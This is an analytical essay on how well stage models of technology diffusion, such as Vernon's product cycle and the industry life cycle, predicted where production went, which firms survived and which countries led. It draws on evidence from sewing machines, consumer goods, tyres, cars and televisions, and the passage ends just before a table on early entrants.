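# How Well Stage Models of Technology Diffusion Have Predicted Industry Outcomes

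## What stage models claim and how to score their predictions

A stage model is a theory that an industry passes through a fixed order of phases, each with its own typical leaders and locations. Economists and historians have proposed such models to explain why steel or television production flourished in one country and later in another, and why an industry that began with dozens of firms often ended with a handful. The models appeal to governments and investors because, if the order is fixed, knowing an industry's current phase helps predict who will lead it next. People now reason this way about artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they should depends a good deal on how well the models predicted outcomes in industries that are now mature.

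### Four families of model

The American economist Raymond Vernon set out the product cycle in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (1966). He argued that firms first make a new product in the rich country where demand for it appears, in practice the United States, and that production moves to other advanced countries and then to poorer ones as the design settles. The model predicts where production will take place, or at least the order in which it will reach different countries. It is much vaguer about leadership, since the factory abroad may well belong to the firm that launched the product at home. Vernon also limited the claim to goods that suit high incomes or save labour, and expressly excluded industrial innovation in general.

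In the industry life cycle model, many firms enter a new industry, most then leave, and a few large ones remain. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, call the phase when the number of firms drops sharply a "shakeout". Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, followed 25 products on the American market from first commercial sale until 1991 and divided each history into five stages: a handful of sellers, a rush of entry, a plateau (which many products skip), a fall in the number of firms, and a mature stage with no steady trend. The number of firms fell in the overwhelming majority of these markets. Between the second and fourth stages, yearly entry dropped from 21% of existing firms to 5%, while yearly exit rose from 5% to 11%. The model therefore predicts that an industry will have few leaders,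 and Steven Klepper's version predicts that most of them will be early entrants, but the model doesn't predict which country they will come from.

Catch-up theory concerns countries that industrialise late. Karl Marx had written that the more developed country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, thought this a half-truth, because a country's backwardness may itself make it develop differently. Fishlow (2003), in a review essay on the book, sums up the pattern Gerschenkron saw in Europe. Britain industrialised through free markets. Germany, starting later and short of capital, relied on large banks, and Russia, further behind still, relied on the state. The more backward the country, the more intervention it needed, the larger its plants, the more it relied on borrowed technology, and the more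 sudden its spurt of growth. Gerschenkron rejected the idea that every country goes through the same stages. His theory still belongs here because it makes predictions from a country's relative backwardness, but it predicts a type of organisation (a bank, a ministry) and a fast rate of growth rather than a future leader.

The economist Moses Abramovitz gave catch-up theory its best-known modern statement in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). He compares two countries replacing old machinery. The leader's old machines were the best available when it bought them, so it gains only what engineers have learned since. The follower's machines were already obsolete when they were installed, so it gains more by replacing them with the best current ones. Productivity should therefore grow faster where it starts lower, and the follower's advantage should shrink as the gap closes.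 Abramovitz added a condition, "social capability", by which he meant roughly a country's education and its experience with large firms and the finance they need. The country with the best prospects is technologically backward but socially advanced. He was explicit that the simple form of the hypothesis does not predict any change in the countries' ranking, including who leads.

Leapfrogging theory explains how followers overtake leaders. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, argue that a lead normally reinforces itself, but that a major new technology can let a low-wage follower overtake a leader whose skill with the old technology makes the new one seem not worth adopting. Lee and Malerba (2017) describe repeated changes of this sort as "catch-up cycles", which begin when a change in technology, demand or policy opens a window of opportunity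 for latecomers. These models predict roughly when leadership is at risk and that the next leader will be one of the followers, but they usually don't predict which one.

Adoption curves and the "hype cycle" are better known than stage models, but they don't predict where a product will be made. The adoption curves of the sociologist Everett Rogers and the marketing scholar Frank Bass describe how many people will use a product and how soon. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, for instance, traces nearly all the variation in how fast households adopt new products to purchasing power, demographics and the nature of the product. The hype cycle, from the consultancy Gartner, tracks expectations about a product. A forecaster could correctly predict the number of television sets in American homes without knowing whether they would be made in Chicago or Osaka.

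### Three things "leading" can mean

Vernon mentions that Singer, the American sewing-machine company, decided to invest in Scotland as early as 1867. The sewing machine had first appeared in the United States. He suggests that by the 1860s Singer's version was highly standardised, and overseas demand was probably large enough that making every machine in one place, especially one with expensive labour, brought no further savings. So production moved abroad, much as the product cycle predicts. But Singer remained an American company and sold more sewing machines than anyone else for decades afterwards.

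A good part of sewing-machine manufacturing was in Scotland, but an American firm held the market and knew how to design the machine and organise its production. Where firms make a product, who holds the market for it, and who can build the best version are three separate outcomes. People confuse them because they often go together, but they can diverge for a very long time. A forecaster in 1867 would have been right to predict that production would spread to cheaper countries, but wrong to conclude that Britain would therefore take over the sewing-machine business, which the product cycle gave no reason to expect.

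The four families differ in which of these outcomes they predict. Vernon's theory is mostly about where production takes place, and the life cycle is about the market. Abramovitz measured productivity, meaning output per hour worked across a whole economy. This is closer to capability, though he pointed out that it also reflects farmland, minerals and accumulated capital. Studies of leapfrogging tend to switch between measures. In *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry*, Lee and Ki (2017) mark Korea's rise by 1998, when the Korean steelmaker POSCO passed Japan's Nippon Steel in output. Tonnes produced don't show which company could make the more difficult grades of steel, so a forecast about output should get no credit for capability, or the reverse.

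### What counts as a successful prediction

The most basic test is whether anyone made the claim before the outcome. In 2017, Lee and Ki used a single framework to explain how steel leadership shifted from the United States to Japan in 1980 and how Korea rose afterward. Their explanation may well be correct, but it doesn't show whether someone with the same theory in 1970 would have picked Korea over Brazil.

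A claim also has to specify a place, a type of firm or a date. Vernon was more specific than most. He suggested in 1966 that poorer countries might come to export standardised textiles, crude steel, simple fertilisers and newsprint. His suggestion is checkable because it names products and a class of country in advance, though it gives no particular country or year. Stage models are generally weakest on dates, even when they get the order of the stages right. In Agarwal and Gort's data, the first stage lasted about ten years on average, with a median of seven. The early, accelerating part of the second stage averaged almost fourteen years, with a median of ten. Because durations vary so much, a forecaster who knows that a shakeout is coming could easily misdate it by a decade.

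The natural standard for judging a stage model's prediction is the persistence forecast, which is simply that today's leader will still lead at the date in question. It requires no theory and no data except who leads now, but it is harder to beat than it looks. Brezis and colleagues themselves help explain why. Producers learn by producing, and the leader produces most, so in ordinary times its lead grows. *Innovation and the Evolution of Industries*, by Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, provides direct evidence for firms. It reports that firms that are more efficient, larger or more profitable than their rivals at one date are very likely to be so later. This persistence weakens slowly as the interval lengthens.

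Something similar shows up for countries. Brezis and colleagues reproduce figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison for output per person in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan (for 1700, only the first two). Applying the persistence forecast from each date in the series to the next gives this:

| Leader at the start | Forecast for | Years ahead | Actual leader | Persistence forecast |
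|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1700 | 1820 | 120 | United Kingdom | Wrong |
| United Kingdom, 1820 | 1870 | 50 | United Kingdom | Right |
| United Kingdom, 1870 | 1950 | 80 | United States | Wrong |
| United States, 1950 | 1979 | 29 | United States | Right |

The persistence forecast was right over 29 and 50 years and wrong over 80 and 120, as one would expect, though four trials are very few and output per person is a crude measure of technological leadership. A prediction of overtaking is therefore worth little without a date. "The leader will eventually lose its place" can never be shown wrong because it has no deadline. The leader probably will lose its place within a century, but usually not within ten years. Agreeing with the persistence forecast is not evidence for a theory either, since someone with no theory would have been equally right.

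For models that predict the number of firms, the equivalent standard is a forecast that the number will stay the same. In Agarwal and Gort's sample, the life cycle model does much better than that forecast if timing is ignored. Agarwal (1998) also found that the time trends in such markets followed the expected pattern for most products. These findings count as a success for the model, but only in predicting market structure.

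Japan shows how the scoring works on a claim about countries. In 1986 Abramovitz reported a widely held opinion that America was about to fall behind Japan, and seven years later Brezis and colleagues wrote that "we may be seeing" this happen. In Maddison's figures, Japanese output per person rose from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 73% in 1979. The claim came before the outcome and named a country, but it had no date, and both papers hedged (Abramovitz was only reporting what others thought). Japan never overtook the United States in output per person, so the persistence forecast was more accurate on that measure.

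The choice of industries can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Lee and Malerba draw their evidence from six sectors (mobile phones, cameras, semiconductors, steel, mid-sized jets and wine), which they present as examples of catch-up cycles. The persistence forecast is bound to do badly in a set of industries where leadership changed. A fair comparison also has to include industries where a challenger tried and failed, and those where nobody seriously tried.

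### Why a theory that fits the past may still forecast badly

Abramovitz compared the productivity of sixteen industrial countries in 1870 with their growth over the next 109 years. The rank correlation was −0.97, a fit rarely seen in social science. A correlation of −1 would mean that countries with lower initial productivity always grew faster.

He called the sample biased because all sixteen countries had become successful industrial economies by 1979, so it left out countries that started poor and stayed poor. Fishlow makes much the same complaint about Gerschenkron, who discussed Austria as a failure but never made failures central to his theory. Data errors can also inflate the correlation, because if a historian's estimate for 1870 is too low, that country's later growth will look too fast.

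Even taken at face value, the fit would have been of limited use to a forecaster. Over the same 109 years, Britain fell ten places in the ranking of sixteen countries, France rose eight, and the other countries on average made no net gain on the United States. The strength of the relationship also varied between periods. It was −0.32 for 1870 to 1890 and −0.90 for 1960 to 1973, but only −0.13 for 1973 to 1979, so the 1960 to 1973 figure would have been a poor guide to the next six years. The theory implies that catching up must slow as the gap closes, but forecasters could not have used it to predict that the slowdown would come after 1973.

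The conditions in these theories are also often visible only in hindsight. Abramovitz admitted of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it", which leaves historians to infer it from whether a country caught up. The problem is milder for the life cycle. Agarwal and Gort define their stages by whether the number of firms is rising or falling, so an observer in the middle of a plateau cannot be sure it is one until the number moves again. The problem is worse for windows of opportunity, because most industries see some change in technology, demand or policy in any given decade, and a historian who knows when the overtaking happened can look for the change that came just before it.

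Making the theories more realistic does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Simulations of catch-up cycles now produce several outcomes besides the standard overtaking: a failed catch-up, a leader that keeps its lead, an old leader that returns, and a market shared by latecomer and incumbent. All of these happen, but a model that allows for all of them rules out very little unless it specifies in advance which conditions lead to which outcome. Binz et al. (2020) begin to do this by sorting industries into types, and find that the speed and disruptiveness of early leadership changes differ significantly among the four they compare. A timetable from one industry is therefore a poor guide to the next. Klepper's *Industry Life Cycles* (1997) likewise concluded that the life cycle describes the early years of many industries, but that others depart from it significantly. After decades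 of such research, Malerba and colleagues hold that it is still difficult to make broad generalisations about the subject.

Finally, a model can become less accurate as the world it describes changes. In a later article, *The Product Cycle Hypothesis in a New International Environment*, Vernon argued that his own product-cycle model had lost some of its force because many of the firms that developed new products had built networks of subsidiaries abroad, and because national markets had changed.

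## American consumer goods and the movement of production abroad

The product cycle is a convenient first case because Vernon himself later reconsidered it. He set out the argument in full in 1966, before many of the outcomes were known, and economists have since tested it against data on American trade, factories and patents.

### How Vernon expected a product to move

Vernon assumed that firms in every advanced country have much the same access to science. But a scientific principle is usually far from being a product people will buy, and someone has to see that developing it is worthwhile. Businesspeople mostly notice what nearby customers want, because information travels more easily over short distances. So a new product tends to come from a firm that already operates in the market that first wants it.

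Demand in the American market of the 1960s was unusual because average income was about twice that of Western Europe, labour was expensive and capital was easy to get. Vernon traced the drip-dry shirt and the home washing machine partly to the high price of laundresses, and the fork-lift truck and the conveyor belt to high industrial wages. He expected American firms to spend more than foreign ones on developing such goods. He thought the firms' closeness to these customers was enough to explain this, without any special national drive to invent.

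Vernon thought an American firm would build its first factory for a new product at home, even though labour was cheaper elsewhere, and he drew on studies of industry around New York to explain why. While the design is unsettled, the producer doesn't yet know which materials and parts it will need, so it wants a wide choice of suppliers close by. It also has to talk constantly to customers and watch its rivals. The first buyers don't care much about price, so a small saving on wages matters less than it will later. Vernon contrasted the great variety of cars on sale before 1910 with the uniform cars of the 1930s.

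Once producers and buyers settle on a standard design, these reasons weaken. The firm can commit to mass production, and it starts to worry about cost. Meanwhile, demand grows in Western Europe as incomes rise there. Under Vernon's rule, the firm keeps exporting as long as the cost of making one more unit at home, plus transport, is below the average cost of making units in a new foreign plant. For example, if an extra washing machine costs $80 to make in Ohio and $15 to ship to Italy, and an Italian plant would make them for $110 each, including the expense of building the plant, the firm exports. If Italian sales double, the plant's average cost might drop to $90, and the firm would then save money by building it.

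Vernon doubted that managers make this calculation unprompted. In the studies he had read, they responded more reliably to threats than to opportunities. For example, if an Italian competitor appears or the Italian government looks for ways to replace imports, the American firm builds a plant in Italy to keep a market it is about to lose. Its American rivals may then follow because they fear being left behind. This account of managers' behavior is plausible, but it makes the timing of the move depend on events that the theory doesn't predict.

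Later the foreign plant may supply other countries and even ship goods back to the United States. In the final stage, poorer countries become attractive places to make the most standardised goods. These goods are made to a known specification and sell on price, so the maker needs to know little about distant customers. A fairly self-contained factory can also produce them without skilled repairmen or specialist suppliers nearby. Vernon called this a "bold projection" and supported it with examples of industries that had moved to the low-wage American South. Makers of cotton sheeting and men's shirts had moved, but makers of high-fashion dresses had been far more reluctant. In electronics, the mass producers of tubes and resistors moved, while firms doing custom work and research stayed near their markets.

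Vernon also thought the argument might explain a puzzle that the economist Wassily Leontief had found in American trade. American exports used less capital per worker than the American goods that competed with imports, even though the country had so much capital. This pattern would make sense if the country exported goods while they were new, and firms made new goods with a lot of labour and little fixed machinery. Vernon said that nobody had tested this explanation rigorously.

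Vernon limited the product cycle to high-income and labour-saving goods, a restriction that later accounts can easily omit. He knew that other countries innovated for their own reasons. Germany had done very well in plastics, perhaps because of concern about its lack of raw materials, and he also credited Japan with many new products. He noted that American aircraft makers chose their sites partly for military security. Applying the product cycle to aircraft, or to any technology that governments treat as strategic, goes beyond what Vernon claimed.

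### What the equations imply about leadership

Economists later put the idea into mathematics. Eriksson, Russ and colleagues (2019), in *Trade Shocks and the Shifting Landscape of U.S. Manufacturing*, restate the first such model, which Paul Krugman published in 1979. It divides the world into a North that invents goods and a South that can make only standardised ones. Each year the North adds new goods equal to a fraction *i* of all existing goods, and a fraction *t* of the goods still made only in the North becomes standardised and moves South. In the long run the North's share of all goods settles at

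*i* / (*i* + *t*)

and a new good stays in the North for 1/*t* years on average. With *i* at 3% and *t* at 6%, the North makes a third of all goods and keeps each one for about 17 years. If standardisation speeds up and *t* doubles to 12%, the share falls to a fifth and the stay to about eight years.

As long as the North keeps inventing, its share never reaches zero, and it stays the leader even though every product eventually moves to the South. This undermines the use of the product cycle as a reason to expect a change of leader, because the model's prediction about who invents matches the persistence forecast. The size of the North's advantage can still change, since its wages relative to the South's rise with faster invention (*i*) and fall with faster standardisation (*t*).

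The formal models also changed Vernon's account of who produces abroad. In his version, an American firm typically opens the foreign factory. *A Dynamic North-South Model of Demand-Induced Product Cycles* (Foellmi, Hanslin and Kohler, 2015) instead has firms in the South copy the product and undercut the inventor, and it assumes that Northern firms do not build plants in the South. Trade statistics look much the same in both versions because the goods come from the South either way, but the original firm keeps the business in Vernon's version and loses it in the other. Even the copying version ends at imitation, and Lee and Malerba object that the product cycle goes no further.

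### Tests on trade and employment data

The earliest evidence came from Vernon, who reported in 1966 that office machinery had repeatedly gone through the expected sequence, in which the United States introduced a product, exported it and later imported it. He also cited Louis Wells's unfinished doctoral thesis at Harvard Business School, and called its first results, on products that sell mainly to people with high incomes, "encouraging". In *Test of a Product Cycle Model of International Trade* (1969), Wells examined American exports of consumer durables, taking into account scale economies, transport and tariffs as well as incomes. Vernon had built the theory with these goods in mind, so a good fit would support it for them but would not show whether it applied to chemicals or aircraft.

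In *The Product Life Cycle Theory*, Mullor-Sebastián (1983) ran three tests of the theory using American trade data that covered more products, in finer detail, than earlier researchers had. She found strong support for the theory's predictions about how groups of industrial products behave on world markets, but individual products fitted less well. She concluded that a developing country should plan around industrial sectors instead of single commodities.

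A group of products probably fits the model better than its members partly because tariffs and patents push individual products off the path in different directions, and these deviations average out. But some products also move backwards through the stages. Grossman and Helpman, two theorists who extended Krugman's model, describe a case that fits personal computers. Southern firms clone the machine and drive the Northern original out of the market, then Northern firms bring out a machine with the next generation of chip and begin exporting again. Someone following computers alone would see exports to the North start, stop and start again, without reaching a final stage.

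*Putting Things in Order* (Feenstra and Rose, 1997) is the most ambitious test of the order of events. It uses data on American imports of 1,434 goods from 162 countries between 1972 and 1994, recording only the year in which each country first sold each good to the United States. If countries move from simpler to more advanced products, they should begin exporting goods in roughly the same order, and it should be possible to rank the countries by how early they start.

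Gaps in the data made it hard to rank goods by the order in which countries began exporting them. In more than 60% of the possible pairs of country and good, the country never exported the good. Suppose Canada begins exporting goods A to E in that order, and Mexico exports only A and then E. Averaging each good's position across the two countries puts E ahead of D, because E was Mexico's second good, even though Canada exported D before E and the Mexican data contain no information about D. Feenstra and Rose dealt with this by estimating how many goods each country had outgrown before the records began.

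Feenstra and Rose's ranking of countries looks sensible. Canada comes first, followed by Britain, Germany, Japan and France, and countries that rank high also tend to have high incomes and fast growth. Mexico is sixth, probably more because of its border and trade arrangements with the United States than because its industry is sophisticated. The published version (Feenstra and Rose 2000) kept the main conclusion.

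The ranking of goods is less reassuring. Furniture, women's outerwear and imitation jewellery rank as simple, as expected. Vinyl chloride and uranium rank as advanced, but so do linseed, slag from ironmaking and wine sediment. The method seems to rank such goods as advanced only because few countries ever sell them to the United States. For manufactured goods, the correlation between a country's own order and the common order averaged 0.44. In the paper's statistical model, that figure estimates the fraction of goods that are exactly where the common order puts them, with the rest scattered at random. The common order was also chosen to fit these same data, so a forecaster using it on new years would probably have done worse.

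Feenstra and Rose also admit that they tested no rival theory. Countries accumulate capital and skills slowly, and a theory based only on those endowments might predict much the same order. The result is therefore stronger evidence that an order exists than that Vernon's mechanism produces it.

Eriksson and colleagues avoid some of these problems by studying one country, which has no internal tariffs or exchange rates. They mapped manufacturing employment across American local labour markets from 1910 to 2011 and followed the industries in which imports from China surged after 1990. They treat these industries' goods as late-stage products because a poor country was by then exporting them to rich ones. The table gives correlations between local employment in these industries and two features of the locality, with all manufacturing for comparison.

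| Feature of the locality | Industries | 1910 | 1960 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents per person, 1890–1910 | Later hit by Chinese imports | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Patents per person, 1890–1910 | All manufacturing | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Manufacturing wages | Later hit by Chinese imports | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Manufacturing wages | All manufacturing | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

In 1910 these industries clustered in the inventive parts of the country more than manufacturing as a whole did. By 1990 they no longer clustered there and had moved to places with lower manufacturing wages and less education. Vernon had seen the same pattern in shirts and resistors, but this evidence covers most of a century and a much wider set of goods.

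Eriksson and colleagues chose the industries by what eventually happened to them, so the study can't show that anyone in 1910 or 1960 could have identified them. Falling transport costs could also have produced a similar drift without any role for invention or standardisation. A locality's access to markets by rail and water in 1890 predicts its 1910 share of these industries better than its patents do. The authors acknowledge this alternative, and their data don't clearly separate the two explanations.

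Their comparison with Japan is more damaging to the product cycle as a general guide. They repeated the analysis for industries that faced a surge of Japanese imports between 1975 and 1985 and found no such pattern of weaker, less educated localities. They argue that Japan was by then much closer to American income levels, so the fact that Japan exported a good was no sign that the good was old. This seems right, but it means that the foreign competition that most worried Americans in those years came largely in industries that the model did not classify as ready to move abroad.

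### Why Vernon drew back

In 1979 Vernon gave figures for both of his reasons for retreating from the theory. He had detailed records of how 180 American firms spread their subsidiaries abroad. When one of these firms took a product line abroad before 1946, there was a 79% chance that it would set up in Canada before Asia; after 1960 the chance was 59%. Canada's share of all their subsidiaries fell from about 23% to 13%. Managers had learned about distant places, and the time between a product's introduction in the United States and its first production abroad was shrinking fast. The original theory assumed that firms knew little beyond their home market, but by the late 1970s companies with factories in many countries usually accounted for more than half of world output in the industries where innovation mattered most.

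The second reason was that national markets had become more alike. Between 1949 and the end of the 1970s, German and French income per person rose from under a third of the American level to nearly equal to it, and Japanese income rose from 6% of the American level to almost 70%. Maddison's series, used earlier, starts Japan higher, probably because it converts yen into dollars differently. If German households want the same goods as American households, a German firm is as likely as an American one to notice that demand first.

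Vernon then described how firms might behave in the new conditions. At one extreme was a hypothetical "global scanner", a company that learns of opportunities anywhere at no cost and picks the best site in the world for each product from the start. The product cycle would hardly apply to such a firm, but he conceded that no real company worked like this. A more realistic type designs one standard product for the whole world, as IBM did with its 370 computer. It fits the old model in keeping the core of its research near headquarters, but departs from it by making components in rich and poor countries at the same time.

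Vernon also explained why the theory had once worked so well. The United States came out of the war with "a storehouse of innovations not yet exploited abroad", and as incomes in other countries rose towards American levels, people there wanted the goods that Americans already had. Much of the model's early success came from this one-off backlog being used up. Vernon still thought the model applied to poor countries, since the gap between them and the rich ones remained.

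By Vernon's own account, the 1966 version held as a forecast of trade among rich countries for little more than a decade. To his credit, he named the assumptions that had failed instead of adjusting the theory to fit the new facts.

### Whether invention follows the factories

Vernon's early model located invention in the home country and included little about what happens to it after production moves abroad. Cantwell (1995) used a hundred years of American patent records to test two claims associated with that model. He rejected the claim that firms almost always innovate in the parent company's home country, but confirmed that technological leaders had historically been the ones to take activity abroad. Over the most recent twenty years, he found, the leaders had moved ahead in building international research networks to draw on the particular strengths of foreign centres.

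The first finding shows only that "almost always" is wrong, not that most invention has gone abroad. The second is at least as useful to a forecaster, because it means that research abroad was often a sign of strength. A firm that opened laboratories in Germany and Japan was more likely to be a leader that was expanding than a leader in decline.

A more worrying possibility for rich countries is that engineers need a factory nearby, so a country that stops making things will eventually stop inventing them. Fort, Keller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Colocation of Production and Innovation* by matching American firms and their individual sites to patents from 1977 to 2016. Firms with at least one American factory took out 91% of patents in 1977 and 54% in 2016. Much of the change comes from companies that never manufactured anything, which doesn't bear on the product cycle. But 18%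 of patents in 2016 went to firms that had given up their American factories. Those that left manufacturing around the time of the 2008 financial crisis sharply increased their imports from China and kept patenting in the United States.

The same data also contain evidence for the other side. Firms took out about 12% more patents when they had a factory within five miles of a research site than when the nearest pair was over sixty miles apart. Fort and colleagues also found that firms with both kinds of site took out over 90% more patents than firms without both, but when they compared the same firm over time, having both was associated with only about 16% more. The gap suggests that much of the difference between firms comes from the kind of firm that has both. Nick Bloom, an economist at Stanford, similarly said at the workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Colocation of Production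 and Innovation* (2022) that such firms may simply have better managers.

Research probably depends on nearby production more in some industries than in others. Lan (2019), in *The Coagglomeration of Innovation and Production*, found that research and production cluster in the same places in most American manufacturing industries. *The Location of Industrial Innovation*, a 2013 working paper from the US Census Bureau, estimates that an average-sized plant makes a large chemical company's research in the same metropolitan area about two and a half times as productive.

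Teresa Fort's explanation for the apparent contradiction was that firms tend to close the large, labour-intensive plants far from their laboratories and keep the nearby ones. If she is right, manufacturing employment can fall a long way before invention suffers, so the total number of factory jobs is a poor warning sign.

All this evidence is about firms that chose where to produce, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A successful product may lead a firm both to expand abroad and to do more research. *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?* (Branstetter, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using a policy change in Taiwan. Until 2001 the government barred Taiwanese companies from making many electronic goods in China. An unexpected change of ruling party led it to lift the ban on 122 products, including laptops and mobile phones, while it kept the ban on others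 for reasons such as national security. This let the researchers use data on 484 firms to compare products that firms were suddenly free to move with products whose rules had not changed.

A simple comparison showed no clear relation between offshoring and patenting. In an analysis limited to offshoring caused by the new policy, a 100% increase cut a firm's patents in the related technologies by 40 to 47%. The effect appeared quickly and lasted at least until 2011. It was concentrated in product patents, with no statistically significant fall in patents on production processes.

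Branstetter and colleagues think the firms' incentives changed. A company that can suddenly make its existing laptop much more cheaply has less reason to spend money on designing a better one. If the cause were engineers losing touch with the factory and their skills decaying, research on production methods should have suffered most, because it depends most on the shop floor, but the opposite happened. The researchers also found a smaller rise in patenting on technologically related products elsewhere in the same firms, which may mean that managers moved the engineers to other work.

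The estimate is less robust than the headline range suggests. Without Foxconn, the largest contract manufacturer, it falls from 41% to 24% for the period to 2007. The effect is strong when the authors compare the newly freed products with those still under the ban, but it disappears when they compare them with products that firms had always been free to move. They argue that firms had already adjusted in the always-free group. That may be right, but those products are also the natural comparison for anyone who suspects that the ban covered unusual goods.

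The study found that Taiwanese firms invented less in the products whose manufacture moved to China and somewhat more in others. Even if accepted in full, this result doesn't show that invention followed the factories or that leadership passed to China. Most of these firms' research stayed in Taiwan throughout. Because the data cover Taiwanese firms, the study can't establish whether Chinese firms learned enough from the new factories to overtake them.

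### What a forecaster could have used

The product cycle model is most accurate about the direction in which production moves. Production of standardised goods did move from rich, inventive places to cheaper ones, both between countries and within the United States, so the model beats the persistence forecast over a long enough period. Eriksson and colleagues grouped American localities into tenths by their 1910 share of the industries that China would later enter. The top tenth still ranked first in 1974 but had fallen to fourth by 1991. A persistence forecast made in 1974 would therefore have failed within seventeen years, even though the same forecast had held for more than sixty years after 1910. Vernon's argument gives forecasters no way to predict when such a change will come.

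The model was even less reliable for single products, as Mullor-Sebastián's results and the low correlation in Feenstra and Rose indicate. A government could have trusted it in 1966 to predict whether poor countries would take over more simple manufacturing, but it would have been little help to a company deciding whether to build a washing-machine plant in 1970 or 1985.

The theory gave almost no guidance on who would lead. American makers of computer disk drives moved production to Asia and, according to a case study that Branstetter and colleagues cite, put the savings into better drives that kept them ahead of mostly Japanese competitors. Most American television makers disappeared in their industry's shakeout. A forecaster using Vernon's article could have foreseen cheaper factories abroad in both industries, but would have had no grounds for expecting the disk drive makers to survive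 and most of the television makers to disappear.

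## Tyres, cars, televisions and penicillin: which firms survive

The industry life cycle should be better than the product cycle at predicting which firms will last, because it describes firms. It also rests on unusually thorough evidence. Economists have counted the makers of dozens of products year by year, and for a few industries have identified every firm that entered, where it came from and when it left.

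### How regular the pattern is

Michael Gort and Steven Klepper documented the pattern in 1982 with data on 46 products, dividing each product's history into the five stages described earlier. They attributed it to changes in who holds useful knowledge. When a product is new, people outside the existing firms know many ways to improve it, so newcomers have a good chance of succeeding. Later, what existing firms have learned from experience is worth more than what outsiders know, and entry is no longer profitable.

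Their records stopped in 1973. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, extended the records to 1991 for 31 of the products and added two newer ones. Seventeen of her products had not reached their last stage when the earlier records stopped, so her study comes close to testing a forecast against later events. She reports that the products followed the pattern with "remarkable consistency".

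Her figures are a little less tidy than that, because the number of firms rose and then fell in only 25 of the 33 products. In seven others, it had not peaked by 1991. These included the combination lock, on sale since 1912, and the two products she had added, contact lenses and video recorders. Contact lenses had been on sale since 1936, but the video recorder was only 17 years old, so its shakeout may still have been to come.

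Predicting when the number of firms will peak is a bigger problem. Among the 26 products that did reach a peak, it came between 5 years after launch (electric shavers) and 53 years after (gyroscopes and outboard motors), with a median of 25. Someone who always guessed 25 would have missed by more than eight years half the time. The date also depends on how one defines the market. Penicillin makers began to drop out soon after the industry started, but Agarwal grouped penicillin with other antibiotics and found that the number of antibiotic makers peaked only after 20 years.

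Agarwal and Gort (1996) found that entry begins to fall before the number of firms does, and that exit keeps rising until the middle of the shakeout. A forecaster who counted new firms each year would therefore get some warning that a shakeout was coming, though one bad year for entry can look just like the start of a long decline.

The pattern isn't confined to old manufacturing industries. Beraja and Buera (2026) report that several digital industries have also concentrated rapidly as they matured.

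### Four severe shakeouts

Klepper and Simons studied American makers of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. In *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper calls these four "extreme cases", so they are useful for studying how a shakeout works but not for judging how severe a typical one is.

In *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly*, Klepper (2002) reports that the number of American car makers peaked at 272 and later fell to 9. Tyre makers fell from 278 to 43, and television makers from 105 to 21. The number of penicillin producers also grew and then fell sharply. Such counts depend on the directory used, and another estimate puts the tyre peak at 178. By 1930 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had more than 80% of the car market, and Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and the future Uniroyal had more than 70% of the tyre market.

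### Why most of the firms left

In 1996 Klepper proposed an explanation based on firm size. Suppose an improvement to the production line costs $50,000 to develop and saves $1 on every unit made over the following year. A firm making 100,000 units saves $100,000, for a net gain of $50,000. A firm making 20,000 units would save only $20,000 and lose $30,000, so it doesn't develop the improvement. The large firm can then cut its price by 40 cents and still recover the development cost. If the small firm matches the cut, it earns 40 cents less on every unit, with no savings to offset the loss.

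The large firm keeps its advantage even if rivals copy each improvement a year later, because it also has the most to gain from the next one. The argument assumes that a small firm can't quickly become large or sell its idea to a large one. *The Industry Life-Cycle of The Size Distribution of Firms* (Dinlersoz and MacDonald, 2005) summarises the model as one in which existing firms grow until newcomers can no longer overcome their advantage of scale. Entry then stops, and the less innovative entrants leave.

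Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald offered a different account in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994). In their model, an industry begins with a basic technology, and a single later refinement lets firms that master it produce more at lower cost. Existing firms and newcomers drawn in by the refinement try to master it, but only some succeed. As more of them do, output rises and the price falls, until firms still using the old method may be unable to cover their costs.

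"The Life Cycle of a Competitive Industry" (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) fitted a model of shakeouts to the American tyre industry, which had a big one in the 1920s. It concluded that the shakeout was triggered by the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine for blending rubber with other ingredients, which raised the efficient size of a firm. Car sales did not seem to explain the exits. None of the other major tyre inventions seems to have raised the efficient size enough to cause another shakeout.

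Most of the evidence from the four industries favours Klepper's account. Klepper and Simons found that all four shakeouts were prolonged and that individual inventions rarely stood out from other improvements. The leading firms also made nearly all the important advances. Of 16 major innovations by tyre makers between 1895 and 1940, Klepper credits firms outside the leading group with a quarter of one. In televisions, he credits such firms with one and a half out of 24. These figures don't show whether leadership or innovation came first, but they fit a process in which size and innovation reinforce each other.

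The case for the mixer is also weaker because the number of tyre makers kept rising until 1922, six years after the mixer was invented. This is consistent with the model, in which newcomers gamble on mastering the new method. But economists have also attributed both the late surge of entry and the exits that followed to another invention, the cord tyre. To forecast with the model in 1916, someone would have had to know which of the industry's many inventions would matter.

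Klepper's model implies that firms gradually shift from improving the product to improving how they make it. Klepper and Simons found that innovation in production methods did rise for many years in cars and tyres, but in televisions and penicillin it was highest at the start, and product innovation increased after the shakeout had begun. Both models also imply that firms eventually become more alike in size as the small ones leave. But in American census data for 1963 to 1997, Dinlersoz and MacDonald found that differences in output, relative to the average, kept growing during shakeouts, though more slowly than before.

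In a third theory, James Utterback and Fernando Suárez attribute the shakeout to the arrival of a "dominant design", a standard version of the product that drives out the others and shifts competition towards cost. Klepper and Simons objected that some designs identified as dominant were not, or appeared at the wrong time to explain the shakeout.

### Early entrants and radio makers

If being large helps a firm grow further, firms that start early should do best, because they have had longer to grow. Klepper gives the following figures for tyres and televisions.

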